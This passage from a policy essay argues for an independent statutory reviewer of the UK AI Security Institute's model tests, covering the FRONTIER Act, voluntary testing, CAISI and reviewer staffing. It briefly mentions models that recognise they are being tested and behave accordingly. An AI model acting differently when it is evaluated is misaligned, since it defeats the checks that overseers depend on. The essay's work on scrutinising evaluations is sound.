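The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against bad tests. A developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify a suspension, and can then go to court. But a company will challenge only a mistake that hurts it. If a faulty test makes a dangerous model look safe, the developer has no reason to complain, and nobody else has the records. A reviewer would be useful mainly for finding such errors.

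None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Objections

Companies voluntarily let AISI test their models early, and they have kept doing so although the National Audit Office already has a right to read AISI's files. The concern that they might stop if another office could read what they hand over is therefore no reason to deny a reviewer access to those files. The concern is more serious if the reviewer can question companies directly, because a company that dislikes the questions can withdraw from testing. The narrow wording of the draft clause makes this less likely but does not prevent it. Compulsory testing would solve the problem,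 but most of the companies are American, so an Act of Congress would do far more than a British one.

AISI needs the kind of scrutiny that police powers do, even though it can't arrest anyone or ban a model. Officials act on its results, and the July incident showed that its tests can affect real people.

This argument has some force for CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. An audit confined to CAISI might find that its tests were excellent but had little effect on the decision. An American reviewer would need a different remit, covering every federal decision to restrict or delay a model on safety grounds, whoever made it. The White House would resist handing over records of those decisions, and GAO might have to go to court for them.

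Annual reports are too slow for judging models. At the rate AISI has measured, the length of cyber task that leading models can complete grows more than fivefold in a year, so a verdict on last year's model will be of little use to a minister deciding about this year's. AISI's methods change more slowly, so an annual report can cover how it chooses tests, counts failures and handles setup errors. The Act would also need to let the reviewer publish short notes soon after a major evaluation or incident, much as Jonathan Hall published notes while Parliament was debating bills. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. The reviewer's findings should do the same.

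Few people can test advanced AI well, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that they increasingly work in the private sector. An office of six would need only a handful of them, and much of the work calls for a careful experimenter rather than someone who has built a leading model. A medical statistician could ask why AISI left a failed run out of the total, and an experienced security tester could judge whether a simulated network was realistic. People who can tell whether a model recognised a test and behaved accordingly are harder to find. Most of them probably have ties to a developer, but the reviewer could hire them for one evaluation at a time and publish those ties. A small office could therefore find the people it needs, but probably not if regulators, private verifiers and several national reviewers all start hiring at once.

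The last objection is that a weak reviewer could be worse than none. Ministers and companies could cite the reviewer's approval, and MPs might stop asking questions. Lord Carlile's reports helped keep a challenge to the port powers out of court, and the US privacy board still publishes without a quorum.

The Act can reduce this danger, which good intentions on the reviewer's part won't prevent. It could require every report to state what the reviewer was unable to see and how far each conclusion depends on AISI's unverified statements, much like the lower assurance levels for private audits. If both the reviewer's and the deputy's posts were vacant, the Act could bar the office from publishing conclusions and require it to announce that nobody was reviewing AISI. Above all, Parliament should refuse to create the office without a legal right to AISI's records, its own technical staff and control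 over publication. If ministers won't accept those terms, an occasional study by the National Audit Office would be safer, because nobody would mistake it for continuous supervision.
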